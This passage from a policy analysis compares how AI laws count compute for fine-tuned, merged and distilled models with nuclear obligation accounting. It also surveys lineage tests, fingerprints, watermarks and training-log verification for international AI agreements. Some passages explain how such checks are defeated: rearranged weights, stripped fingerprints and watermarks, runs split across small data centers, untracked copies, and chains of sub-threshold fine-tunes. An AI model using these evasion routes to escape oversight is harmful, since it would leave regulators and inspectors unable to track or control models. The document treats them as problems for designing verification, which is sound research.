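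The guidelines explicitly exclude the compute used to train the teacher, so the base model's 2×10^26 FLOP do not count toward the student's total, however closely the student imitates it. They also exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text. If the base model's answers were already on the internet, the student would count as a model of 5×10^24 FLOP.

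The developer of a student model may be unable to make this calculation. If it buys the teacher model's answers through an online service, it knows how many tokens it received but usually not how many weights the teacher used to generate each one. The guidelines require only a documented estimate, but the result depends heavily on the teacher's size.

For merged models, the Commission counts the compute behind all the weights that go into the merge. A merge of two unrelated models that each took 6×10^24 FLOP would count as 1.2×10^25 FLOP, even though the merging took almost no compute. Developers more often merge fine-tunes of a common ancestor, and the guidelines do not specify whether to count the ancestor once or twice. A merge of two light fine-tunes of a model that took 6×10^24 FLOP would exceed the threshold only if the ancestor is counted twice.

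The test merge is simpler. Its base model alone took well over 10^25 FLOP to train, so the merged model also exceeds the threshold. The company that made the merged model adds only the small amount of compute used for the other fine-tune, so the company does not become a provider under the one-third criterion.

How the law treats a modified model also depends on who modified it. When the original provider modifies its own model at any point from the first large training run onward, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the provider's existing duties continue. If another company does the same fine-tune, the one-third criterion applies instead.

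### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that develop "frontier models" to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model.

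This clearly stops a company from splitting its own training into several runs to stay below the threshold. The rule is less clear when one company trains the base model and another modifies it. If the original run counts no matter who performed it, every fine-tune of the base model is a frontier model, because it starts at 2×10^26. If only the developer's own compute counts, the fine-tune has used just 10^23, and even the continued training, at 8×10^25, is below the threshold.

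SB 53 also defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. This favors the narrower reading when deciding who has duties. A fine-tuned model might then technically be a frontier model even though the company that fine-tuned it was not a frontier developer. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so many small fine-tuners would be exempt from them under either reading.

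California's SB 53 has no rule for distillation, but New York's RAISE Act originally did. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from another frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The test student, at $7 million, would have qualified, but one trained with half as much compute would not have. Amendments in March 2026 removed the clause and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and has no provision for students trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

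The deleted clause was the simplest attempt to cover distillation. It would not have required anyone to add the teacher's compute to the student's, but it would have required proof that the developer had used a frontier model as the teacher. It would also have covered a $7 million student regardless of how much the student had learned from the teacher.

### The US AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took a different approach in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule controlled exports of AI chips and, for the first time, of AI model weights. Exporters would have needed a license to export the weights of any "closed" model (one with unpublished weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations. Companies based in the United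 States and 18 partner countries and territories could have used an exception if they met security conditions.

The rule never took practical effect for model weights. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. But in May 2026, *Part 748* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations still contained a procedure for classifying AI models under the rule.

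The rule counted the operations used in pre-training and in "any subsequent training", whichever company performed them. If the base model was closed, the fine-tune therefore had a total of slightly more than 2×10^26 operations and needed a license, as the base model did. The model made by continued training also needed one, and the merge almost certainly did, since its weights came from the same training.

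The rule did not control the published weights of open models or most closed models built from them. It controlled a closed model derived from an open one only if the additional training used more than 2.5×10^25 operations or 25 percent of a reference amount, whichever was higher.

The reference amount was based on the most advanced open model, not simply on the parent model's compute. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary of the rule, describes it as the compute used for that open model. The rule's second note refers more precisely to the number of operations that the best published methods would need to match that model's abilities. If that number were 2×10^26, the threshold for additional training would be 5×10^25 operations. The wording could also refer to the derived model's own total of 2.8×10^26, which would put the threshold at 7×10^25. The continued training,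 at 8×10^25, is controlled under either reading, while the fine-tune and the merge are not.

The rule went further on distillation than any of the other definitions. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model (the teacher), the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train the teacher. Variants of one model counted as a single teacher, so a developer could not avoid the rule by collecting data from several versions.

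With a closed base model, the student's total becomes:

5×10^24 + 6.7×10^24 + 2×10^26 ≈ 2.1×10^26 operations.

The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to write the answers, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. The student now needs an export license, although its own training used only a twentieth of the threshold. With an open base model, the third term disappears and the total falls to 1.2×10^25.

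The 10 percent threshold is more abrupt than the nuclear ratio rule for mixed fuel, which covers a share of the plutonium even below its threshold. At 10 percent, none of the teacher's training counts, but just above that, all of it does. A developer could avoid the rule by using slightly fewer of the teacher's answers, or by publishing them. The drafters did prevent double counting, so if one model generated data for two others and both taught a fourth, the first model's training would count only once.

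The Diffusion Rule did not restrict access to models through online services. A foreign company could buy the answers it needed to train a student model without a license, and would have to make the compute calculation only when it wanted to export the student's weights. The teacher's developer, however, would hold most of the numbers needed for that calculation.

### Weights trained on supplied chips

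Export law normally applies to things that leave the United States, but the Diffusion Rule's "foreign direct product rule" also covered weights that had never been there. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), AGORA's copy of the operative text, covers a model abroad if it meets the 10^26 test and a company produced it in a plant whose equipment includes chips under US export control. A note adds that this includes models since fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise modified.

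A company outside the United States that trained a model on controlled chips would have needed to comply with US licensing rules before sending the weights to another country, even if it had designed the model itself, collected its own data and employed only its own engineers. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this on the grounds that many foreign developers rely on chips made with American technology, and that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips.

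This is the closest parallel in AI law to the nuclear rule for plutonium made in a safeguarded reactor. In both cases, controls apply because of the equipment used, regardless of where the fuel or the weights came from.

Safeguards on a reactor depend on an agreement that the state has accepted, whereas the United States wrote the foreign direct product rule on its own and applied it to companies in countries that had made no such agreement. A government that objected could have refused to help enforce the rule, and the rule itself gave US officials no right to inspect a foreign data center for undeclared models.

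A second part of the Diffusion Rule was closer to a supply agreement. A data center operator could apply for advance approval to receive large numbers of chips. The conditions included meeting security standards, reporting on the chips and letting US officials review records, including on site. Outside the partner countries, the operator could not train a controlled model without permission, but it could fine-tune one if the fine-tuning used no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training.

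For the base model, that limit is 5×10^25 operations, so the approved operator could have made the fine-tune without permission but would have needed permission for the continued training. The condition works like a consent right. It is also based on the parent's actual compute, unlike the 25 percent test for models built from open weights.

The parallel with nuclear material fails most clearly when a model is published. A state cannot end safeguards on plutonium by giving it away. The Diffusion Rule, however, did not control published weights, and its conditions for data centers did not prevent a company from deliberately publishing a model. A foreign developer could therefore have ended control over its model by releasing it to everyone, including the countries the rule was meant to keep it from.

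### The test models compared

The table applies each definition to the four test models, assuming that a different company made each one. The Diffusion Rule entries also assume that the derived models are closed and that no open model is more capable than the base model. If the base model is closed, these entries further assume that open models remain below 10^26 operations. The last row applies the nuclear wording "produced in or by the use of" by analogy, without any exemptions.

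| Definition | Fine-tune, 10^23 | Continued training, 8×10^25 | Merge | Student, 5×10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | Derivative | New covered model | Probably a derivative | Not covered |
| SB 1047, final version | Not a derivative if read literally | New covered model | Probably a derivative | Not covered |
| EU guidelines | Modifier is not a provider | Modifier becomes a provider | Modifier is not a provider | Own provider; systemic risk presumed |
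| SB 53 | Depends on whether base compute counts | Depends on whether base compute counts | Depends on whether base compute counts | Not a frontier model |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Frontier model, at $7 million |
| Diffusion Rule, closed base model | Controlled | Controlled | Almost certainly controlled | Controlled |
| Diffusion Rule, open base model | Not controlled | Controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |
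| Nuclear wording, by analogy | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The definitions agree most about continued training, because it uses enough compute to count under most of them. They agree least about the student model. Its total is 5×10^24 operations if only its own training counts, 1.2×10^25 if generating its data is included, and 2.1×10^26 if the teacher's training is included. The largest figure is more than 40 times the smallest, and each is correct under some law's definition.

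### Responsibility for a derivative

Most of these thresholds decide which company is responsible. Under SB 1047, the fine-tuner's duties began at 3×10^25 operations, and below that point the original developer remained largely responsible for the derivative. The EU's one-third criterion also determines whether someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. In both cases, the original developer keeps its duties for the original model whatever the modifier does.

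The nuclear rule for produced material determines whether safeguards continue when a state turns one material into another. The rule rarely has to settle who is responsible, because the state has accepted the duty and must report on the plutonium whichever of its laboratories or companies made it. That duty does not change when a new operator takes over a reprocessing plant.

AI laws that regulate companies cannot rely on a single accountable party in this way. If a company fine-tunes the base model with 10^23 FLOP and removes its safeguards, that company has no duties as a provider under the one-third criterion. The base model's provider has to assess systemic risks that it can reasonably foresee, but it may not know that the fine-tune exists. SB 1047 tried to address this by requiring developers to take reasonable care that people could trace the actions of derivatives back to them, but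 its requirement to secure and shut down models covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them.

A sequence of small changes widens the gap. Suppose three companies, one after another, each train the model further using 30 percent of the base model's original compute. The final model has had 90 percent more training compute than the original, but no company has passed the one-third threshold. Nuclear safeguards, by contrast, would apply to the material through every generation, subject to the rules for small quantities and mixed fuel.

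The Diffusion Rule is closest to the nuclear approach because it controlled the weights themselves. If the base model was closed, each company in the sequence would have needed a license to export its version, since all the earlier training counted. But if the base model was open, each company could have added less than the permitted amount of training and published the result. The next company would then apparently have received the full allowance again, because it too would have started from a published model.

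A treaty could avoid much of this difficulty by making each state responsible for all the derivatives in its territory and letting it divide the duties among companies. The treaty would also have to bind governments, which these laws mostly do not. SB 1047 defined a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, so it would not have applied to a military that fine-tuned a covered model itself. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Diffusion Rule could have stopped a company from sending weights to a foreign army, but it did not require governments to declare what their own forces had made from models they already held.

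## How derivation is traced in nuclear accounts and in AI models

Once a plant has mixed uranium from several suppliers, nobody can tell which atoms came from which supplier. Australia sells uranium on condition that no buyer uses it for military purposes, but its safeguards office accepts that it cannot track the atoms. The Australian foreign ministry's *Uranium Exports and Production* describes a typical route. A Japanese utility buys Australian uranium, and companies convert it to a gas in Canada, enrich it in France, make it into fuel in Japan and reprocess the used fuel in the United Kingdom. The same plants also process uranium from other countries.

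Suppliers therefore attach their conditions to quantities in an account. *Meeting with NMMSS Users Community to Discuss Foreign Obligation Reporting Requirements* (Shoemaker, 2022) defines a foreign obligation as one government's commitment to another about how it will treat nuclear materials and equipment. Material recorded in the accounts as subject to such a commitment is "obligated".

### Obligation codes

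In the United States, about 420 companies and government sites report to the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS) database, which processes around a million transaction records a year. Each country's obligations have a code, such as 31 for Australia and 32 for Canada. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which runs the European Union's nuclear safeguards, has a similar system. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) requires operators to put the right code on their inventories and inventory change reports. Operators may still physically mix material with different codes unless a supply agreement forbids it.

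One kilogram can carry several labels, because countries also attach obligations to material they process. GAO's *Nuclear Material* (2016), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, gives the example of uranium mined in Australia, converted with Canadian technology, enriched with European technology and made into fuel with Japanese technology. The fuel may carry obligations to all four suppliers, and anyone who uses it must meet each one's conditions. The code list of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, includes combined codes for common cases, such as material with obligations to both Australia and Euratom.

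Two conventions determine which material carries an obligation. Under the equivalence principle, when obligated material is mixed with other material and can no longer be distinguished from it, an equivalent quantity of the mixture becomes obligated. Australia doesn't accept lower-quality material as equivalent, so natural uranium cannot replace enriched uranium. Under the proportionality principle, if obligated material makes up a certain share of the input to a process or reactor, the same share of the output is obligated, including the plutonium. The Australian safeguards office, in a passage reproduced in the Australian Parliament's *Equivalence and Proportionality*, compares the system to a bank, where depositors expect to get their money back but not the same notes and coins.

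ASNO's *Output 1.3* lists about 225,000 tonnes of Australian-obligated material around the world at the end of 2020. More than 60 percent was depleted uranium left over from enrichment. Australia had exported uranium ore concentrate, but the total included 218.5 tonnes of plutonium that foreign reactors had made from its uranium. By the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms, that is enough for about 27,000 weapons, although all but 1.5 tonnes was still in irradiated fuel.

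ASNO concluded that all of this material was satisfactorily accounted for and that nobody had used any of it for non-peaceful purposes that year. The office relies heavily on reports from partner governments, which it checks against shipping documents, its own calculations of how much plutonium reactors produce, and the IAEA's findings.

### An example with two suppliers

Suppose a fuel plant blends 60 kilograms of uranium subject to supplier A's conditions with 40 kilograms subject to supplier B's, both enriched to 4 percent. A reactor burns the fuel, leaving about 94 kilograms of uranium and one kilogram of plutonium. Most of the rest has become fission products. The operator then wants to send half the used fuel to another country.

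| | Supplier A | Supplier B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium in the fresh fuel | 60 kg | 40 kg | 100 kg |
| Uranium in the used fuel | 56.4 kg | 37.6 kg | 94 kg |
| Plutonium in the used fuel | 0.6 kg | 0.4 kg | 1 kg |
| Uranium in the shipped half | 28.2 kg | 18.8 kg | 47 kg |
| Plutonium in the shipped half | 0.3 kg | 0.2 kg | 0.5 kg |

Both suppliers have an interest in the shipment, and if their agreements contain the usual consent rights, either can refuse it. Unlike the IAEA's ratio rule for mixed reactor cores, proportionality has no threshold, so supplier B would keep a claim on some of the plutonium even if it had provided only 4 kilograms of the uranium.

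If a company in a third country, C, had enriched all the uranium, everything in the table would also carry C's label. The accounts would then show 200 kilograms of obligations on 100 kilograms of fresh fuel. Each supplier's account is separate, so this is not double counting.

If supplier B objects to the destination, the operator could apply to exchange obligations, swapping B's labels on the shipped half for an equal quantity of A's labels on the half that stays. The shipment would then contain 47 kilograms of uranium and 0.5 kilograms of plutonium, all under A's conditions. B's full 37.6 kilograms of uranium and 0.4 kilograms of plutonium would remain in the country, along with the rest of A's. The exchange would not change either supplier's total or require moving any fuel.

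### Exchanging obligations

Such exchanges are routine. GAO counted 817 of them between US facilities from October 2003 to November 2015. Commercial companies made 98 percent of them, and nearly all swapped obligated for unobligated material, which carries no foreign conditions. Utilities often prefer fuel with few labels because it needs less bookkeeping, and exchanges also avoid the cost and risk of transporting uranium. One company told the auditors that its plant "could not operate" without exchanges.

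Hembree and Beacom explain the US procedure with an example in *Process for Obligation Exchanges/Swapping*. One facility submits a form with the action code X to give up Australian obligations on 500 kilograms of uranium and Canadian obligations on another 75 kilograms. The second facility accepts these obligations with a form marked Y. It must already hold at least 575 kilograms of unobligated uranium of the same type. The two lots must match in quantity, isotopic composition and chemical form.

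Euratom's rules are similar. To make an exchange, an operator must apply and state the weight, enrichment and chemical composition of each batch, and how it intends to use the material afterwards. The European Commission can authorize a plant to use "pool accounting", in which all the pooled material carries a single code in the main inventory reports. The operator must still know the total amount of material under each supplier's conditions at all times and report it every month.

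### Criticism of paper exchanges

Exchanges have drawn political criticism in Australia. The Australian Parliament's *Obligation Exchanges* records allegations that Euratom was laundering South African uranium by swapping labels, and that Australian-obligated material had been exchanged for "phantom" material. A related complaint concerned uranium enriched above 20 percent, which requires Australia's prior consent. John Kerin, the minister responsible at the time, replied that the transaction had met the terms of Australia's agreement with Euratom. After an exchange, the highly enriched uranium was under US safeguards and an equivalent amount of material remained under Australian safeguards.

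Kerin's answer shows that the accounts balanced, but also confirms that an exchange can take material outside a consent right. Regulators can close this gap by treating a change of label as if the material itself had moved. In reply to an October 1986 memo about a "flag swap" of Canadian and US material in Europe, Peterson, an assistant director at the NRC, called the swap the functional equivalent of sending US material from Euratom to Canada. The NRC did not object but wanted the government to process the swap formally as a retransfer. According to Hembree and Beacom, US authorities generally approve an exchange if they would have allowed the physical transfer.

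Military use is a harder case. To make tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons, the United States needs low-enriched uranium without foreign obligations. The supply of this uranium is shrinking because the last plant producing it stopped enriching in 2013. In 2014 and 2015, three commercial facilities each made an exchange to preserve unobligated uranium for tritium production.

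Suppose a power company is about to burn 100 kilograms of unobligated uranium, while a warehouse holds 100 kilograms under Canadian conditions. If they exchange obligations, the power reactor burns uranium with the Canadian label, and the warehouse keeps 100 kilograms that the government may use to make tritium for weapons. The exchange does not change how much unobligated uranium exists that day, but without it the reactor would have used up 100 kilograms that the weapons program could use. The uranium left in the warehouse may physically be what Canada supplied.

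The Australian safeguards office argues in DFAT's *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports* that Australian-obligated material adds nothing to the quantity or quality of military material, even if both pass through the same plant. This is correct at any single moment, because the military can never withdraw more than the unobligated total. Over time, though, foreign supplies for civilian reactors let a country save its own uranium for weapons. Exchanges make this easier, but it would happen without them too, as long as the country has enough obligated uranium to run its power reactors.

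*Australian uranium*, an article in the campaigning newspaper Green Left, quotes the writer Richard Broinowski as calling the accounting itself "tenuous, and subject to distortion or abuse". The US audit offers some support for this. GAO found the exchange data generally accurate, but 17 of the 169 US facilities with obligated material had at some point carried a negative balance, meaning they had promised more obligated material than they held. Most of these were brief reporting delays, but one negative balance lasted 18 months, from February 2006 to August 2007, and remained through three rounds of reconciliation.

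The United States' yearly reports to its partners generally give national totals, so the supplier may not see a shortage at one plant. According to GAO, by June 2019 officials had introduced a report for monitoring balances at each facility and were writing a handbook on the rules.

### Comparing the weights of two models

Unlike atoms of the same isotope, which are identical, two models trained separately differ in almost every weight, so a model may carry evidence of its origin. Lineage tests estimate statistically whether one model was made from another. Researchers developed them mostly to help developers enforce licenses and protect intellectual property.

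The most direct tests compare the two models' weights. A model consists of layers of small computing units whose order within a layer is arbitrary. Training starts from random numbers, so there is no reason to expect the seventeenth unit in one model to resemble the seventeenth in a separately trained model. Fine-tuning changes the units slightly but leaves them in the same positions.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The tester measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles the units of one model in a way that does not affect its behavior and measures again. After many shuffles, the result is

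p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled copies).

If the original pair is more similar than all of 99 shuffled pairs, p is 0.01. Two models with independent random starts would produce a value that low at most 1 percent of the time, whatever their training data. Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with published weights and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked when one model had been heavily fine-tuned.

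An inspectorate would need a much stricter threshold than 1 percent. If it compared 1,000 models with 50 declared ones, it would make 50,000 comparisons, and a 1 percent error rate would produce about 500 false alarms among unrelated pairs. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, it would need a threshold of one in a million.

The exact error rate also holds only if nobody has tried to hide the connection. A developer can rearrange a model's weights so that they no longer line up with the parent's but the model behaves as before. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that first works out which units in the two models correspond. It still worked after such changes, and after individual layers were retrained from scratch. It also identified which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2. This test has no mathematically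 guaranteed error rate, although in experiments its results behaved as if it had one.

These tests detect common origin, which is a broader relationship than a derivative clause would cover. If a state's declared model and its military model are both fine-tunes of the same published model, the tests will show that they are related even though neither came from the other. Inspectors would need dates or training records to determine which model came first.

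The tests also miss distillation when the student starts from its own random weights. Weight comparison could probably connect every test model in the previous section to the base model except the student.

Similarity between two models is weak evidence that one was derived from the other unless the test's error rate is known. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro model and those in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and concluded that Huawei had built on Alibaba's model. Huawei denied it. The correlation's value as evidence depends on how often unrelated models of similar design score as high, and the two sides had no agreed test for that.

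### Testing outputs alone

A state may refuse to let inspectors examine its model's weights, and a company may offer its model only through an online service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for such cases that only requires sending prompts to the suspected derivative and its possible parent. The test measures how often the two models give the same output and compares this with how often unrelated models agree.

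Suppose the suspect and the parent choose the same next token for 620 of 1,000 prompts, while the most similar unrelated model agrees with the parent on 480. The gap of 140 is more than six times the typical chance variation. If heavy further training reduced the 620 to 500, the gap would be only 20, which is smaller than typical chance variation, and the tester would need many more prompts to conclude anything.

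Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 real models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. Between 90 and 95 percent of the models the method flagged were derived from the suspected parent, and it found 80 to 90 percent of all the derived models. The largest model tested is hundreds of times smaller than a model with a trillion weights.

The share of flags that are correct would also change outside the experiment, because it depends on how common derivatives are. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 models, 100 of which derive from a declared model. A test that detects 85 percent of the derivatives and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other models would produce 85 correct flags and 99 false ones. Such a test is accurate enough for choosing which models to investigate, but not for accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

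A more powerful approach uses the developer's record of the order of its training data. Developers normally shuffle this data, and models tend to memorize text from late in training better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a suspect model's memorization follows the original model's training order. Since that order was random, an unrelated model should show no connection with it.

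Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 fine-tunes, with 1 to 12 billion weights, of the open model families Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong connection arising by chance was around one in 100 million or less. The tester has to estimate how likely the suspect model is to produce particular passages, which takes more access than reading a few answers. A variant that uses only text can work with a few hundred tokens if the developer repeats the last part of the original training several times with the data in a different order. Otherwise, it needs several hundred thousand tokens.

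Under a treaty, a state could deposit the order of its training data with an inspectorate when it declares a model. If the order were deposited later, a developer could choose it after seeing the suspect model and make almost any model look related to its own.

### Fingerprints planted by the developer

A developer can also fingerprint a model in advance by training it to give unusual answers to a few secret questions. Anyone who knows the questions can later put them to a suspect model through an ordinary online service. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) fingerprinted 11 widely used models this way without affecting their normal behavior. The fingerprints survived later fine-tuning that changed only a small share of the weights.

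The false alarm rate can be very low. If an unrelated model had a 1 percent chance of giving each secret answer, its chance of matching at least five out of ten would be about one in 40 million. A derivative that had lost half its fingerprints would therefore still be identifiable.

Each fingerprint question becomes useless once the person running the suspect model knows about it, so developers need a large supply. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted 24,576 fingerprints in a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. The model performed as well as before, and the fingerprints persisted through standard fine-tuning. A supplier with that many could give each customer a copy with different fingerprints and find out whose copy had leaked. The fingerprints would then serve as an obligation code carried in the model itself, which is not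 possible with uranium.

A fingerprint that survives ordinary training may still fail against a state that wants to remove it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten recent fingerprinting schemes against someone who controls the suspect model and tries to avoid identification. The attacks defeated all ten while keeping the model useful. A match is still strong evidence of descent, but failing to find one does little to show that a model is independent. Fingerprints also cannot help with models released without them, and a student model trained only on answers to ordinary questions would probably never learn the secret answers that identify the original.

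### Traces of watermarked text

Watermarks can be used to detect distillation. A watermarked model uses a secret key to favor certain tokens slightly as it writes. Readers don't notice, but somebody with the key can count the favored tokens. A student model trained on enough of this text picks up some of the same preference. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) borrowed a nuclear term for this effect in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*.

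Researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 7 billion weights on text that included answers from a watermarked model. With access to the fine-tuned model's weights, they could detect the watermark even when only 5 percent of the training text carried it. Chance alone would produce a signal that strong less than once in 100,000 times. Detection is harder through an online service that returns only text.

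A tester can detect even a small preference if the sample is large. Suppose the watermark favors half of all tokens. An unrelated model would choose favored tokens about 50 percent of the time, and over 100,000 tokens chance would typically shift that share by only 0.16 percentage points, so a student that chose them 51 percent of the time would stand out. But further training on ordinary text weakens the preference. If a fifth of it remains, the tester needs 25 times as many tokens for equally strong evidence.

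Deliberate removal again erases the trace more effectively than ordinary training does. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a student's developer could remove the inherited watermark while keeping what the student had learned. Watermarked answers also spread across the internet, so a developer may train on them without knowing it. A positive result therefore shows that the teacher's text reached the student, but doesn't show that anyone set out to copy the teacher.

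The table compares the tests. The last column assumes a student that its developer trained from scratch on the teacher's answers to ordinary questions.

| Test | Access to the suspect model | Reported result | After further training | Detects the student? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | Full weights | All related pairs found among 210 | Survives extensive fine-tuning | No |
| Output agreement | Prompts and answers | 80–90 percent of derivatives found; 90–95 percent of flags correct | Weakens as answers diverge | Uncertain |
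| Training order | Likelihood of given passages | Strong evidence in all but six of more than 40 fine-tunes | Survives most fine-tunes tried | Uncertain |
| Planted fingerprint | Prompts and answers | Works on 11 models in one study | Survives standard fine-tuning | Probably not |
| Watermark trace | Weights for best results | Detectable with 5 percent watermarked text | Weakens | Yes, if the teacher's text was watermarked |

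### Tracing through training records

All these tests start from a finished model and work backwards. Nuclear accountants record each step as it happens, and AI developers could do the same. A training log would list the weights that a run started from, the data and code it used, the chips it ran on and the weights it produced. To identify weights without revealing them, the developer could record a hash, which is a short code calculated from the weights file. Altering even one weight changes the hash. If the final hash in one log matches the starting hash in another, the second model is derived from the first, and a chain of logs could document any number of generations.

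Inspectors would need to check the log, because the developer writes it. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights during training, so that inspectors could later repeat parts of the run and see whether they get from one snapshot to the next. The less of the log is false, the more segments inspectors must repeat to have the same chance of catching it. If a run has 1,000 segments and inspectors repeat 100 at random, they have about a 65 percent chance of hitting at least one falsified segment when there are ten, but only a 10 percent chance when there is one. To trace derivation, inspectors should always check the first segment, because a model that started from random numbers should be unable to write a coherent sentence in its earliest snapshots.

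Tracing distillation would require records from both the company that runs the teacher model and the student model's developer. In the US nuclear database, the shipper and the receiver each report a transaction, and 74 kinds of automatic check compare their reports. The teacher's company could likewise record how many tokens of answers it sold to each customer, and the student's developer could record how many it bought and trained on. A mismatch between these records would be a reason to ask the companies for an explanation. The system would fail if the student's developer bought the answers through intermediaries that did not report.

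Inspectors would also need to know whether any training runs were missing from the logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of everything its chips have done. Inspectors verify the register, partly by repeating declared work in a data center that both sides trust, and then check whether the chips had enough unexplained time for a forbidden training run. This resembles the nuclear material balance, in which an operator compares the stock recorded in its books with the stock it measures and reports the difference as "material unaccounted for".

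A compute balance works much better for large training runs than for derivatives. A data center with 20,000 chips that each perform 4×10^14 useful operations a second can perform about 6.2×10^25 operations in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 97 percent of the chips' time, the remaining 3 percent could supply about 1.9×10^24 operations. That is far too little for a secret training run of 10^26 operations, but enough for 18 fine-tunes of 10^23 each. To rule out even one such fine-tune, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.8 percent of the chips' time.

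*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) deliberately limits its proposals to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which spares smaller users but leaves out most fine-tuning. It suggests six mostly independent layers of verification, including security features in the chips, devices that monitor the data passing between them, and protection for whistleblowers. The technical layers will probably be vulnerable to circumvention until research advances. One unsolved problem is how to recognize code and data designed to pass a partial rerun of the training. Scher and Thiergart add that developers could spread a covert run across many small data centers, so they prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for hidden sites.

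Undeclared copies are a more basic problem. If someone removes 10 kilograms of plutonium from a store, a good enough measurement will reveal the loss. But copying a model leaves the original file's hash unchanged and takes almost no computation, so neither the hash nor the compute balance would reveal the copy. A fine-tune of that copy on unregistered chips would also be missing from the records.

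Scher and Thiergart see promise in combining strong security that keeps the weights inside a data center with close monitoring of the center. This could reduce the number of secret copies, but it cannot recover any that left before monitoring began. To link such a copy to the declared model, inspectors would have to find it or gain access to its outputs, and then rely on a lineage test.

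## Consent rights over retransfer and reprocessing in US supply agreements

An obligation code shows whose conditions apply to a batch of nuclear material. For material from the United States, the conditions come from section 123a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Congress tightened the section in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Varnum, in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation*, traces the change to India's 1974 nuclear test and to the US government's interest, months later, in nuclear agreements with Israel and Egypt.

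### The nine conditions

Section 123a requires every civil agreement to contain nine conditions. All nine cover more than the items the United States ships, though to differing degrees. The table separates material that a recipient produces with supplied items from the recipient's own material that has merely been used in a supplied reactor. "Special fissionable material" here replaces the US term "special nuclear material", which means much the same.

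| Condition | Covers material produced with supplied items? | Covers the recipient's own material used in a supplied reactor? | Binds nuclear-weapon states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards continue while the recipient controls the items | Yes | Special fissionable material only | Yes |
| 2. IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. No explosive or other military use | Yes | No | Yes |
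| 4. Return on demand after a nuclear test or the end of IAEA safeguards | Yes | No | No |
| 5. No retransfer without US consent | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6. Adequate physical security | Yes | Special fissionable material only | Yes |
| 7. No reprocessing, enrichment or certain other changes without US approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Storage of separated plutonium and similar material only at approved sites | If recovered from supplied material | If recovered from that material | Yes |
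| 9. The same conditions apply to what the recipient makes with sensitive nuclear technology | Yes | As above | Yes |

Only the second and fourth conditions exclude the nuclear-weapon states. China, for example, must promise not to use American fuel, or plutonium made from it, for its military. It does not have to accept inspection of all its peaceful activities, and the United States has no statutory right to demand the material back. Agreements on military nuclear cooperation follow separate rules.

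The president can exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions by finding that the condition would seriously harm nonproliferation goals or endanger US security. An exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a resolution approving it, whereas an ordinary one takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it. According to Kerr and Nikitin, all the agreements in force are ordinary ones, although Congress passed a law in 2006 to free cooperation with India from some of the requirements.

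### "Produced through the use of"

Most of the conditions apply to special fissionable material "produced through the use of" supplied items. Like "produced in or by the use of" in the IAEA's rules, this phrase covers plutonium made from American uranium and plutonium made from domestic uranium using neutrons from American fuel. It also covers plutonium made from domestic uranium in an American-supplied reactor.

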